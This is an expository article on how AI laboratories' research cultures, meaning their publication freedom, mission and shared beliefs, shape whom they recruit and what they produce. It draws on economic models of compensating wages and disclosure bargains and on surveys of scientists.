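# How a lab's research culture affects whom it attracts and what it produces: publication freedom, mission and ideology at AI laboratories

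## What research culture means and how AI labs differ

Research culture is the set of working rules and shared beliefs that a research organisation uses to decide what to study, what to disclose and why the work matters. AI labs differ widely in these rules and beliefs. Stanford University forbids secret research on its campus, while frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, keep many of their methods secret. Some labs hire mainly for skill, while others look for people who share a purpose, or a belief about where AI is heading and how dangerous it may become.

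Labs with different research cultures also differ in what they pay, how much computing power they own and whom they already employ. This makes it hard to tell whether the differences in culture matter, for instance whether freedom to publish attracts better scientists or a mission keeps them from leaving.

### Terms

The term "research culture" comes from science policy. The usual definition is in *Research culture*, a policy page of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences: "the behaviours, values, expectations, attitudes and norms of our research communities". The academy adds that culture influences careers and determines how people do and communicate research, but for AI labs this still has to be shown. An independent report for UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, uses the same definition but says the term "remains loosely defined". The narrower sense given at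 the start, a lab's rules and beliefs about what to study, what to disclose and why, leaves out much that the Royal Society includes, such as diversity and the recognition of technicians.

Publication freedom is the extent to which researchers can decide whether and when to publish their results. The American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges agreed on a strong version for American universities in the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*. It entitles academics to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided they do their other duties. Freedom to choose a topic is separate, since a company could assign the topic and still let researchers publish the results. Stanford University's *Principles concerning research* also grants scholars the freedom to choose their topics.

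Mission commitment is how far a lab selects staff for a stated purpose and holds them to it. Ideology, in the neutral sense used here, is a set of beliefs about AI's future, its dangers or the right technical path that members are expected to share. The two often occur together, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has written down both. Its stated purpose, in its incorporation papers, is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of ...". The software developer Simon Willison quoted this on his blog and found the wording unchanged in every version after the first, up to 2024 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic set out its beliefs in *Core views on AI safety* (2023): that AI's impact may rival the industrial revolution's, perhaps within a decade; that more computation makes AI systems predictably better; and that nobody yet knows how to make very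 powerful systems behave reliably. A researcher could endorse the purpose but doubt the forecast. Anthropic acknowledged that the whole picture might be wrong and that working on AI might have biased its staff. In October 2026 it still warned prospective shareholders that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

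A formal mission is weak evidence of commitment in this sense. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted. That obligation applies to the company, and an outsider can infer little from it about what a new researcher must believe. Anthropic's remark in the 2023 document that its safety concerns shape hiring is more relevant. Anthropic also publishes safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly as a "forcing function" to make departments coordinate on them. But these are the company's own accounts, and a study of commitment would need evidence of whom it turned down.

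### Open science and trade secrecy

The classic account of openness as a rule of conduct comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, named four norms to which scientists hold one another:

- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it.
- "Communism", which later writers tend to call communality: findings belong to everyone, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition.
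- Disinterestedness: the institution checks and rewards scientists in such a way that serving knowledge is also in their own interest.
- Organized skepticism: scientists suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence.

Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of the second norm, and he thought that norm incompatible with treating technology as private property.

Economists have since explained why both arrangements survive. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so society gains when the discoverer discloses it. But once the idea is public, hardly anyone has a reason to pay for it. *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (David, 2003) describes how universities solve this problem. They pay scientists a basic salary and add a variable reward, mostly reputation, for being first to make a discovery. Scientists can collect that reward only by publishing. Companies instead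 keep control of the idea and sell what it makes possible. David regards the two systems as complementary because open research enlarges the stock of knowledge, proprietary research turns it into products, and neither does well for long without the other.

The U.S. Code (2021) definition of a trade secret covers methods, processes and program code. *Trade Secret—Defined*, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, sets out three tests: other people who could profit from the information do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means; the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret; and its secrecy gives it economic value. Under the second test, a company that lets its researchers discuss a training method at conferences may lose its legal claim to the method. The company therefore has a reason to make discretion a habit, even about work beyond the few results that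 matter commercially. Information that an employee holds only in memory can also qualify as a trade secret.

Real universities fall short of Merton's norms. *For Money or Glory?*, a study of secrecy among academic scientists, attributed its growth to commercial ties and the race to be first, even though the reward for being first is supposed to encourage disclosure. The boundary between academic and industrial research is especially blurred in AI, since companies publish conference papers and professors work with companies. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared how academic, industrial and mixed teams handled papers and the accompanying code, starting from some 9,000 publications in four areas of AI. Academic and industrial practice still differed greatly. Mixed teams were closer to industry in their practices, and did better with both their papers and their code.

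### Two scales and five kinds of lab

Openness and commitment are separate scales, and a lab can be high or low on either. A university group is typically high on openness and low on commitment, since it publishes its work and lets its members think what they like about AI's future. The machine-learning team of a trading firm may be low on both, because it keeps its models secret for profit and doesn't need its members to share beliefs about AI. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, is high on both and treats open release as part of its public-interest mission. Part of Anthropic's work combines strong commitment with restricted publication. The company wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It does publish much of its safety research, in the hope that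 others will use it.

So a lab can be open about some subjects and closed about others, and its mission can be the reason for both. But outsiders cannot easily tell why a lab withholds information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware and training data, and the company cited both competition and safety as reasons.

Religious colleges are an older example of combining a creed with scholarship. The AAUP's 1940 statement allowed colleges with religious or other aims to limit academic freedom if they stated the limits in writing at the time of appointment. By 1970 the association had stopped endorsing such exceptions, noting that most church-related institutions no longer wanted them. Requiring written limits was still sensible, because applicants who know the limits can decide whether to come.

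The table lists the main kinds of AI group in late 2026. In the first row, the purpose comes from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab's *About Us*, and the publishing rule comes from Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969, last revised in 2016). The last column shows when each lab stated or followed the practice, because labs change their rules. Google DeepMind, for example, has tightened its own.

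| Kind of group | Example | Stated purpose | Publishing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab | New discoveries and the training of the next generation of researchers | No secret research; sponsors may normally delay a paper by at most 90 days (policy of 2016) |
| Open corporate lab | DeepSeek, China | General AI, pursued out of curiosity and for the long term | Released its R1 model for anyone to download, with a paper on the training method but without the training data (2025) |
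| Closed frontier lab | OpenAI | General AI that benefits all of humanity | Publishes selected research and safety reports; withheld the size and training data of GPT-4 (2023) |
| Mission-driven company | Anthropic | Advanced AI developed responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | Publishes safety research; generally withholds work on capabilities (2023) |
| Non-profit institute | Allen Institute for AI | AI research for the common good | Released its OLMo language models with their training data and code (2024) |

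The labels overlap, since OpenAI also has a mission statement and Anthropic is also a frontier lab. Stanford's rule has exceptions, including delays of up to 24 months for multi-site clinical research. But when the university decides on appointments and promotions, it backs the rule by disregarding work that its advisory board cannot inspect, a sanction that no company in the table has reason to copy.

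### Sorting and effects on the same person

A lab's culture could affect who joins and who stays, which is called sorting. It could also change what a given researcher produces once there. Merton faced this distinction in 1942 when he asked why fraud was so rare in science. One explanation was that science recruits unusually honest people. He saw no satisfactory evidence for this and thought it more plausible that scientists behave well because expert colleagues can check their results, but he offered no test that could have settled the question.

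A comparison of two labs' output does not settle it either. Suppose an open lab and a closed lab employ ten researchers each. In a year the open lab publishes 40 papers and the closed lab 20. At least three stories fit:

1. The open lab has attracted people who would write four papers a year anywhere, and the closed lab people who would write two. Culture has sorted them and changed nobody's work.
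2. All twenty researchers are equally able. Any of them would produce four results a year in the open lab and two in the closed one, perhaps because outside criticism helps. Here the whole gap is an effect on the same person.
3. All twenty are equally able and each produces four results wherever they work, but the closed lab releases only half of them. Its research is as good as the other's, and only the public count is lower.

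If the closed lab adopted the open lab's rules and kept its staff, its paper count would stay at 20 in the first story and rise to 40 in the other two, but it would do more research only in the second. Following a researcher who moves from the open lab to the closed one partly helps to distinguish the stories. If the researcher still publishes four papers a year after the move, that points to sorting, while a fall to two is consistent with both the second and third stories. Researchers who move are also unusual, since someone who has lost interest in writing papers may choose the closed lab for that reason.

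### Research designs that can separate them

Difference-in-differences is the commonest remedy. It compares the change in a group that experienced some event with the change in a similar group that did not. Say that a lab begins to require management approval for every paper, and its researchers go from 4 papers a year each to 2.5. At a similar lab with no new rule, the figure slips from 4 to 3.5 over the same period. The estimated effect of the rule is the first change minus the second:

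(2.5 − 4) − (3.5 − 4) = −1 paper a year

The comparison assumes that, without the approval rule, the first lab would have changed as the second did. This assumption fails if the rule arrived together with, for example, a merger or a turn towards products. Sorting can also distort the estimate. If the keenest publishers quit over the rule, the lab's average falls even though nobody who stayed has changed. A careful study therefore follows named individuals from before the rule was introduced, including those who later leave.

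Stein (2024), in *Incentives in Science*, a set of lecture slides on the economics of research, describes a large study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues. They identified 12,935 star scientists, 452 of whom had died prematurely while still active in research, and compared the subfields of those who died with similar subfields whose star was still alive. After a star's death, output in the subfield rose. The increase came from people who had never collaborated with the star, most of whom were new to the subfield.

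Stein and Ryan Hill went further by using a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that separates similar people or projects almost at random. In structural biology, scientists deposit the structure of a protein confidentially in a shared archive some months before they publish. Hill and Stein used these deposits to identify pairs of teams that had both finished work on the same protein before either knew the race was over. Based on the teams' past records, winners and losers could expect citation counts within one of each other, but the winners averaged 28.9 citations and the losers 24.3. Because the teams were so similar beforehand, most of that gap is plausibly due to coming first.

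AI labs seldom provide such a clean comparison, because they change their publication rules for their own reasons, often when money and competition are changing too. Another way to hold the person constant is to compare job offers that one researcher has at the same time, as the economist Scott Stern did with biologists. This method shows what researchers want from a job, which helps explain who joins which lab, but it can't show what they would go on to produce.

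### Rival explanations

Pay is the most obvious alternative to culture as an explanation for whom a lab attracts. A closed lab can hire researchers who would rather publish if it pays them enough. Houssard attributes industry's pull on new AI talent to money, computing power and large datasets, and cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies.

Company shares, unlike salary, give employees a reason to stay. Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public on October 26, 2026 (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026). An employee who holds stock in a company about to list may wait for the sale whatever they think of the mission, and outsiders can't tell this from loyalty. Employees' beliefs also affect the financial incentive, since someone who expects AI to transform the economy will value the shares more highly.

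Computing power also affects whom a lab attracts and what it produces. Anthropic argues that some safety methods work only on large models and that some dangers may appear only in very capable ones. If so, a safety researcher might join a frontier lab just for access to its models and do work there that was impossible at a university, even if the lab's culture played no part. The success of Houssard's mixed teams may likewise owe more to a company's computing power than to its norms.

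Good researchers also want to work with other good researchers, so a lab's early lead in talent can sustain itself. Culture may have attracted a lab's first few stars and influenced no one since, in which case recent recruits would name only the stars as their reason for joining. But stars don't attract everyone. In the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, newcomers arrived after the leading figure had gone.

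## Economic and organisational theory of who joins which lab

Suppose a researcher has offers from two labs. One pays $400,000 a year and keeps its work secret, and the other pays $300,000 and lets its staff publish. A researcher who would give up $150,000 to be able to publish takes the second job, while one who would give up only $50,000 takes the first. The $100,000 gap is a compensating wage difference, which is the pay people give up for a job feature they like, or the extra pay they demand for one they dislike. Its size depends on how much the last few researchers the open lab needs to hire would give up to publish. If plenty of researchers are keen to publish, the open lab can fill its posts while paying much less than its rival.

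*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared job offers made to the same biologist and found that firms which allowed publication offered about 25% less. Comparing average pay at open and closed labs wouldn't reveal this difference, because open labs may also attract abler people, who cost more.

### Freedom to choose projects

Researchers may also accept lower pay to choose their own projects. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, work out when an employer should give them that choice. They treat a line of research as a series of stages, where each must succeed before the next can start and only the last yields a product. At every stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which may move the project forward, or an alternative that does nothing for it. Nobody knows which approach the scientist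 will prefer until the work begins.

Let R be the wage a scientist accepts if free to choose their approach, and z the extra pay they want for following the approach they like less. The scientist prefers the practical approach with probability α, and that approach succeeds with probability p. Success at the current stage is worth Π.

- A free scientist, as in a university, costs R and succeeds with probability αp. The expected return is αpΠ − R.
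- A directed scientist, as in a company, always takes the practical approach and succeeds with probability p. But the scientist knows that they may have to do work they dislike, and asks for R + (1 − α)z. The expected return is pΠ − R − (1 − α)z.

The second return minus the first is (1 − α)(pΠ − z). Freedom is therefore better when pΠ < z, meaning the practical work is worth less than the scientist would charge to do it unwillingly. This tends to happen early in a line of research, because success is worth little while many uncertain stages remain.

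For example, a research line might have three stages and lead to a product worth $3.3 million, with R at $100,000, z at $300,000, and both α and p at one half. A directed scientist then costs $250,000 and succeeds half the time, while a free one costs $100,000 and succeeds a quarter of the time. Each stage is valued by working backwards from the product, because success at one stage is worth the expected return from the next.

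| Stage | Value of success | Return if directed | Return if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | $3,300,000 | $1,400,000 | $725,000 |
| Middle | $1,400,000 | $450,000 | $250,000 |
| First | $450,000 | −$25,000 | $12,500 |

No company would start this line, though any company would gladly take it over after the first stage.

Aghion and colleagues give a longer, eight-stage example in which employers also decide how many scientists to hire. If scientists are free for the first three stages, the research line leads to a product 7.8% of the time. If a company takes over after the first stage, this falls to 4.4%, because the company finds scientists expensive and hires only about two for the second stage. The example favours freedom, however, because it sets academic wages at zero, which lets a university hire without limit.

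In a second version of the model, the alternative approach sometimes opens a new line of research. A company ignores these new lines because they are too far from a product, so its ideas should lead to fewer and less varied later ideas than a university's.

Aghion and colleagues doubt that a company could keep a promise to give its scientists freedom. Once money is at stake, a manager can force them to take a particular approach, for instance by buying equipment that suits only that approach. An AI lab could do the same when it allocates computing power. Aghion and colleagues note that Google and 3M let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests, and explain this by the effort a manager needs to learn enough about a project to direct it. That effort becomes more worthwhile as the product gets closer, so the same company should direct its scientists more over time and pay them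 more to accept it.

The model fits AI less well where research needs a lot of computing, because it leaves out that cost. If each researcher needs computing worth C at every stage, freedom can cover its costs and beat direction only if R + C is less than αz. In the three-stage example, a C of $50,000 is enough to rule that out. The argument for freedom therefore applies better to theory and small experiments than to large training runs.

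### Sharing a mission

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2004) models employees who care about their employer's mission. The employer cannot observe how hard they work, so it pays a bonus b if a project succeeds. An employee who shares the mission also values success itself at m. Effort e is the probability that the project succeeds, and the employee's disutility from it is e²/2. The employee therefore chooses e = b + m.

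The employer, who values success at v, sets the bonus that maximises its own expected gain, (v − b)(b + m). As long as v is larger than m, this gives

b = (v − m)/2 and e = (v + m)/2

If v is 0.6, an employee who is indifferent to the mission (m = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A believer with m = 0.2 works harder for a smaller bonus, getting 0.2 and succeeding 40% of the time.

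When other employers make good offers, however, the employer must pay what the employee could get elsewhere, less m. Effort then depends only on the outside offer, so the believer accepts lower pay but no longer works harder than anyone else. Besley and Ghatak use this to interpret the finding that American non-profit hospitals tied managers' pay more closely to results as market competition increased. AI labs compete hard for researchers, so a mission-driven lab can probably expect to pay less but get little extra effort.

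Competition also sorts people by mission. Besley and Ghatak show that an arrangement of employers and employees is stable only if everyone works for an employer who shares their mission. Otherwise, some employer and employee could both gain by pairing up differently. In their application to schools, a single official curriculum set halfway between the wishes of two groups of teachers leaves both groups less motivated than two different schools would.

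A well-matched organisation is also harder to change. The employer's gain rises with v + m, so it has to consider how staff will react to anything new. Suppose a new product would raise v from 0.6 to 0.7, but staff would see it as a betrayal and m would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. A purely commercial employer would go ahead, but the mission-driven one would refuse because its total would fall from 0.8 to 0.75. Staff may also fear that the employer will drop the mission once it has hired them, and Besley and Ghatak suggest that non-profit status or a board of trustees can reassure them.

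Their model assumes that employers can see what applicants believe, which is implausible for AI labs. High salaries and valuable shares give applicants a good reason to profess beliefs they don't hold. A lab that pays less than its rivals partly filters such people out, while one that matches the best offers has to rely on interviews to identify them.

### Papers, patents and secrecy

*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, working paper 2013, published as an article in 2017) treats publication as part of a bargain between a firm and a scientist. Before a project starts, they agree on a wage, how much to publish and whether to patent. The scientist wants recognition, and the firm worries that disclosure will help a competitor enter its market. They choose the publishing and patenting terms that maximise their joint gain and use the wage to divide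 it.

For example, suppose that a result is worth $10 million to a firm with no competitor and $4 million to a firm with one. The scientist values publishing it at $500,000. If the paper raises the chance that a competitor enters by 5 percentage points, it costs the firm $300,000 on average. The two sides can then agree to publish in return for a lower wage. If they bargain as equals, the wage falls by $400,000, which leaves each side $100,000 better off. If the paper raises the chance by 10 points, it costs the firm $600,000 on average. No wage cut could then satisfy both sides, so the result stays secret.

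A patent can rescue the paper. If it stops half of the competitors whom the paper would have brought in, the cost falls back to $300,000 and publication goes ahead. A patent also makes the invention public, so a paper on the same invention gives away little more. On the other hand, a patent that imitators can easily get round may help them more than it hinders them. The firm and the scientist can therefore end up in four positions:

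| | No patent | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| No paper | A paper would cost the firm more than the scientist values it, and a patent would help imitators on balance | The patent keeps imitators out, but a paper would still cost too much |
| Paper | The scientist values the paper more than it costs the firm, and a patent would not help | The patent protects the firm well enough to make the paper cheap |

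Stronger patents should therefore lead to more papers, the opposite of what many critics of patenting expect. Gans and colleagues point to Human Genome Sciences, a gene-research company that published 52 papers in 1999. After American officials tightened the rules on gene patents, it published fewer than 40 a year from 2001 to 2004. But this is one company, and it filed more patents in those years.

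Patents probably give AI training methods little protection, because a lab can seldom tell how a competitor trained its model. If so, a lab should keep its valuable methods secret and publish results that competitors can't profit from. Much safety research may be of that kind. Anthropic publishes safety work and withholds work on capabilities, a practice it attributes to its mission, but a lab without a mission might do the same for commercial reasons.

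Gans and colleagues then extend the model to include later researchers. Scientists also want these researchers to cite them, which can only happen if the later researchers publish too. A norm of publishing, or of not publishing, may therefore persist because everyone follows it. If a few large labs stop publishing, scientists at other labs could get less recognition for their papers.

*Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) found that companies can benefit when outsiders build on their papers, although under the bargain such attention is mainly a danger, because it helps competitors and may advertise the firm's best scientists to other employers. The study used papers published by publicly traded American companies between 1990 and 2012. Promising results attract both outside interest and company money, so a simple comparison would mislead. Shvadron therefore used the fact that some papers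 happened to appear in the same journal issue as work by prominent authors, and so probably found more readers. When outsiders built more on a company's papers for this reason, the company kept more of its researchers and invested more in science. The companies' own patents directly cited only 7% of their papers, but a further 33% were linked to those patents through outsiders' work. The design depends on readers leafing through journal issues, which AI researchers hardly do today. It also covers only papers that companies chose to release, and those they withheld may have been riskier to publish.

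### How an organisation grows alike

The economic models take people's tastes as given. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider considered how repeated hiring and leaving affect an organisation. People apply where they expect to share the values (attraction), the organisation picks applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who fit badly leave (attrition). AURA Lab, a university research group, suggests looking for attraction and selection in recruitment messages and onboarding.

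Hiring and departures can increase the share of staff who agree with a lab's founders, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical lab of 100 people, 60 share the founders' view of AI. Each year 10% of these believers and 20% of the others leave, and believers fill 80% of the vacancies. After a year the lab has about 65 believers, and the number eventually settles near 89. If both groups left at the same rate, it would settle at 80, so hiring accounts for most of the increase in this example and the difference in departure rates for the rest.

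Founders differ in what they want people to have in common. In the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They asked founders what model of organisation they had had in mind, and sorted the answers by what was meant to keep employees, whom the founder wanted to hire and how the firm would control the work. Of 36 possible combinations, a few accounted for most firms. Three of them resemble choices that AI labs face:

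- Under the commitment model, founders hire people who fit the firm's values and hope to hold them with a family-like bond. Colleagues keep one another in line.
- Under the star model, founders hire elite people for their long-term potential, offer them challenging work and trust their professional judgement.
- Under the engineering model, the most common, founders hire for skills that the firm needs now. Challenging work keeps people there, and colleagues again provide the control.

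The remaining types rely on formal procedures or on close supervision by the boss.

Using data on more than 100 firms from 1991 to 1995, Baron and colleagues found that more employees left when a firm changed its model. The departures were concentrated among the most senior staff, and turnover hurt the firm's later performance. A later study from the same project, summarised by Rigoglioso (2007) for Stanford's business school, found that firms that changed their model were three times as likely to fail. It also found that the star and commitment models served young firms best, while formal control worked better in larger ones, so a successful start-up may need to change its model as it grows, despite the risk.

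These results may exaggerate the harm. Firms often tightened control to cut costs, so financial trouble could have caused both the change and the failure. Founders were also recalling intentions from typically about six years earlier, and the researchers classed unclear answers as engineering. The link between a change of model and the loss of senior staff is more convincing than the figure for failure, because the researchers had a specific reason to expect long-serving employees to leave when the terms they had joined under changed.

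### Testable predictions

Applied to AI labs, the theories lead to predictions that data on offers, staff and papers could test:

- Among several offers to the same researcher, those with more freedom to choose projects or to publish should pay less. Equal pay would suggest that AI researchers care little about such freedom, or that it makes them more productive and the lab shares the gain.
- As a line of research approaches a product, managers should assign more of the work and pay should rise, even for people whose job titles stay the same.
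- Believers should accept less from a lab whose mission they share than from a similar lab without one. When competitors raise their offers, the mission-driven lab should follow but keep a discount.
- A lab should withhold more papers as its commercial lead becomes more valuable, starting with the methods that are easiest to copy.
- Beliefs among a lab's staff should converge as the lab ages, and leavers should hold more unusual views than those who stay. If people change their views after joining, persuasion is at work as well as sorting.
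- When a lab abandons its founders' way of hiring and managing, long-serving staff should be the likeliest to leave.

On some points the theories pull in different directions:

- If publication mainly advertises researchers to other employers, those with much-cited papers should leave sooner. Shvadron's results suggest that their employers will manage to keep them.
- In Besley and Ghatak's model, a lab that changes its mission recovers once it has replaced the staff who objected. The Stanford results point to lasting damage, so a test would have to follow the lab for several years.
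- A shared mission should increase effort, but Aghion and colleagues expect some of the best new lines to come from people who ignore their employer's priorities. A like-minded lab might then produce more work on fewer topics, and a study that counted only papers would miss the loss.
- For Aghion and colleagues, freedom gives way to direction as a product gets closer. For Gans and colleagues, papers can continue right up to the product if the firm has good protection against imitators. Both could be true of a lab that assigns every project and still publishes the results, so a study needs to record who chose the project separately from who approved the paper.

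## Job offers and company records on the freedom to publish

Stern surveyed biologists between June 1998 and June 1999. Most had finished a first research post and were looking for a permanent one. He found them through four American research institutions, two job fairs and a website for biologists' CVs. Sixty-six had at least two research job offers, for a total of 166. The offers came from established companies, start-ups, government labs, medical centres and universities. The biologists reported the salary for each offer, whether the employer allowed publication and how freely they could choose projects.

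### Several offers to one biologist

Differences in ability can completely hide the pay cut scientists take to be able to publish, unless a study compares offers made to the same person. Suppose a secretive company would offer a star biologist $80,000 and an open company would offer $60,000, while a less sought-after biologist would get offers of $60,000 and $45,000. Each would take a 25% cut to publish. If the star joins the open company and the other biologist joins the secretive one, both earn $60,000, and a salary survey would show no pay cut.

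Stern separates two effects that push pay in opposite directions. Scientists like to publish, so a company that lets them do so can pay them less (the preference effect). But a company whose scientists take part in open research may also learn of discoveries sooner and get more from its own research, and it may share that gain with them through higher pay (the productivity effect). His comparison measures only the net effect. If scientists accept lower pay to publish, the preference effect is the larger of the two, and they could value publishing at more than the pay they give up.

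| Comparison | Salary difference where the employer allows publication | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, ignoring who received them | +3 | 18 |
| Offers to the same person | −27 | 11 |
| The same, allowing for promotion prospects, signing bonus and stock options | −24 | 10 |
| The same, allowing also for the type of employer | −18 | 10 |
| The same, leaving out university and postdoctoral jobs | −14 | 8 |

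The figures are differences in the logarithm of salary, multiplied by 100. They are close to percentages, though −27 means about 24% less pay. The estimates in the last two rows are smaller than about twice their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

The often-cited 25% discount therefore comes partly from comparing companies with universities. The estimate in the last row is closer to the choice between two AI companies, but it is smaller and less certain. It also rests on limited evidence. Of the 166 offers, only 116 came with an answer about permission to publish, and 91% of those allowed it, which leaves about ten that did not. Only biologists who held both an offer that allowed publishing and one that did not can be used to estimate the difference.

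Stern's other measures support the same conclusion. Biologists also rated each employer's incentives to publish on a five-point scale. Among non-academic offers, a rating at the top of the scale was associated with a salary about 20% lower than a rating at the bottom. Of 53 people who ranked their offers by freedom to choose projects, only 16 put the best-paid job first.

An open company could also get more research for its money, even if openness made no individual scientist more productive. Earlier research had estimated that drug companies that rewarded publication were about 40% more productive in research. Stern points out that a company paying its scientists 20% less could hire nearly 15% more of them with the same budget, which would account for more than a third of that advantage. In the survey, biologists who commanded higher salaries were also somewhat more likely to accept a job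 that allowed publication, so better recruits may explain some of the rest.

### How much the taste for publishing varies

An average discount shows little about how many scientists would accept secrecy. In *The Price of Silence*, the management scholars Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for jobs in industrial research. The jobs differed only in the chance to publish, so the gap between a person's answers is that person's price for giving up publication. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

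*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) reports on a larger survey of more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Almost no amount of extra pay would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up without extra pay.

This need not contradict Stern, because the premium depends on how many people a secretive employer wants. Of ten equally able candidates, four might ask nothing extra to give up publishing, while the others ask for $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $50,000 and $100,000. A secretive lab that needs four people would pay no premium. If it needs seven and pays them all the same, it would have to offer $20,000 more than an open lab. Stern's biologists may also have cared more about publishing than most people who go into industry, since they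 had stayed in research after their doctorates and had attracted several offers.

Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, however, asked for more money to give up publishing and expected higher pay wherever they worked. In an earlier working paper, Sauermann and Roach (2011) concluded that able scientists are no cheaper than others at a company that lets them publish, and cost even more at one that doesn't. A secretive lab can save money by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, at some risk to quality, or it can pay for the best. The frontier labs can afford the best, so their restrictions may raise their wage bill without changing the quality of their recruits.

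People also sort themselves between universities and industry before any employer makes an offer. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources. A closed AI lab with a lot of computing power would attract such people even if its secrecy had no appeal, and an open company might have to pay them extra to write papers.

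Some respondents wanted to publish to advance science, while others hoped that papers would get them a better-paid job. The second group may accept a low salary now and leave once their papers have led to a better offer. The employer's saving is then temporary, and a survey of starting salaries overstates it.

All these answers are hypothetical, so respondents could say that no salary would make them give up publishing without having to turn down a real offer. Stern's data have the advantage that real employers had made the offers. But a hypothetical question can vary the freedom to publish alone, while two real jobs differ in many other ways.

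### What AI researchers thought in 2019

Neither survey focused on AI researchers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 of them, conducted in September and October 2019, all of whom had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. That year, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator, GPT-2, for eight months, citing the danger of misuse. The answers are dated, since they predate ChatGPT and the secrecy that followed it.

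Researchers were far more likely to say that authors must always share a general description of their methods (84%) than the trained model (22%). They placed code and training data in between, as things to encourage but not require. Most of these researchers would have been satisfied with a company that kept its models private, as long as it published its methods.

A majority (59%) also agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it higher priority. Researchers who think some results are dangerous to release may see a ban on publishing as a reason to join a lab, whereas Stern's reasoning treats it as a drawback that the employer must pay for. If they do, a safety-minded lab could restrict publication without paying a premium to the people it most wants.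 The survey didn't ask about pay, so this remains a conjecture.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industrial researchers in their views on sharing. But everyone in the sample had recently published at a top conference, which leaves out industrial researchers who had stopped publishing or never started, so the finding may not contradict the sorting that Roach and Sauermann describe. Only 17% of those invited replied, and academics were more likely to reply.

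Respondents were also stating opinions rather than making choices. In the same survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but nobody had to act on that answer.

### Publishing to recruit

If researchers value publication, a company short of staff has a reason to allow more of it. Nur Ahmed, a management researcher then at MIT, looked for this effect in American AI companies by combining 200 million job advertisements with 1.1 million publications (*Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*). Companies that tried harder to recruit AI staff published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were hiring.

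A company that expands its research will both hire and publish more, so a correlation between hiring and publishing would not show that recruiting caused the papers. Ahmed therefore used differences in how exposed each company was to AI. Exposure raises a company's demand for AI staff, and he assumes that it affects AI publications only through that demand. This assumption is open to question, because a company whose business depends heavily on AI may also do more AI research and would publish some of it even without recruiting in mind.

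He also used a machine-learning method to judge the papers and found that companies under pressure to recruit published work of less commercial value. General growth in research does not explain this result as well, because it should produce valuable and less valuable papers alike. A company that wants to please scientists without helping competitors would publish the less valuable ones, as the bargain described by Gans and colleagues implies. A recruit who judges a lab's openness by its number of papers could be misled, because a lab can publish more while withholding its most important results.

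*The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* (Page and Heston, 2020) covers the largest companies, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, from 2013 to 2019. Their advertisements for researchers with machine-learning skills rose more than sevenfold, while the number of AI publications stayed roughly constant. Publications should have risen steeply too if recruiting pressure were the main influence on publishing.

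Both findings can still be true. Ahmed estimates how many papers a company publishes compared with what it would have published under less pressure to hire. That pressure could have increased the number of papers while other factors, such as growing commercial value, reduced it. Advertisements are also a poor measure of research done, because a company may advertise the same post repeatedly or fail to fill it. Page and Heston, who tracked the trend without trying to find its cause, acknowledge that papers may have come to need more work, or that less of the research may have been suitable for publication.

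Ahmed's argument rests on scientists' bargaining power, and it predates the current race between frontier labs. He presented a version of it in a seminar called *The Big Reveal* in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Researchers can bargain when they are in short supply, but they may ask for money or computing power instead of the freedom to publish.

### When outsiders build on a company's papers

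Publication may also help a company keep its staff and let it benefit from outsiders' research that builds on its own. In 1986 two IBM researchers published the discovery of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Sixteen IBM patents later cited the paper, and another 563 cited research by outsiders that built on it. Shvadron estimates that the first group was worth $146 million to IBM and the second $1.9 billion. IBM might have obtained some of those patents without publishing the paper, so the benefit of publishing may have been smaller than these figures.

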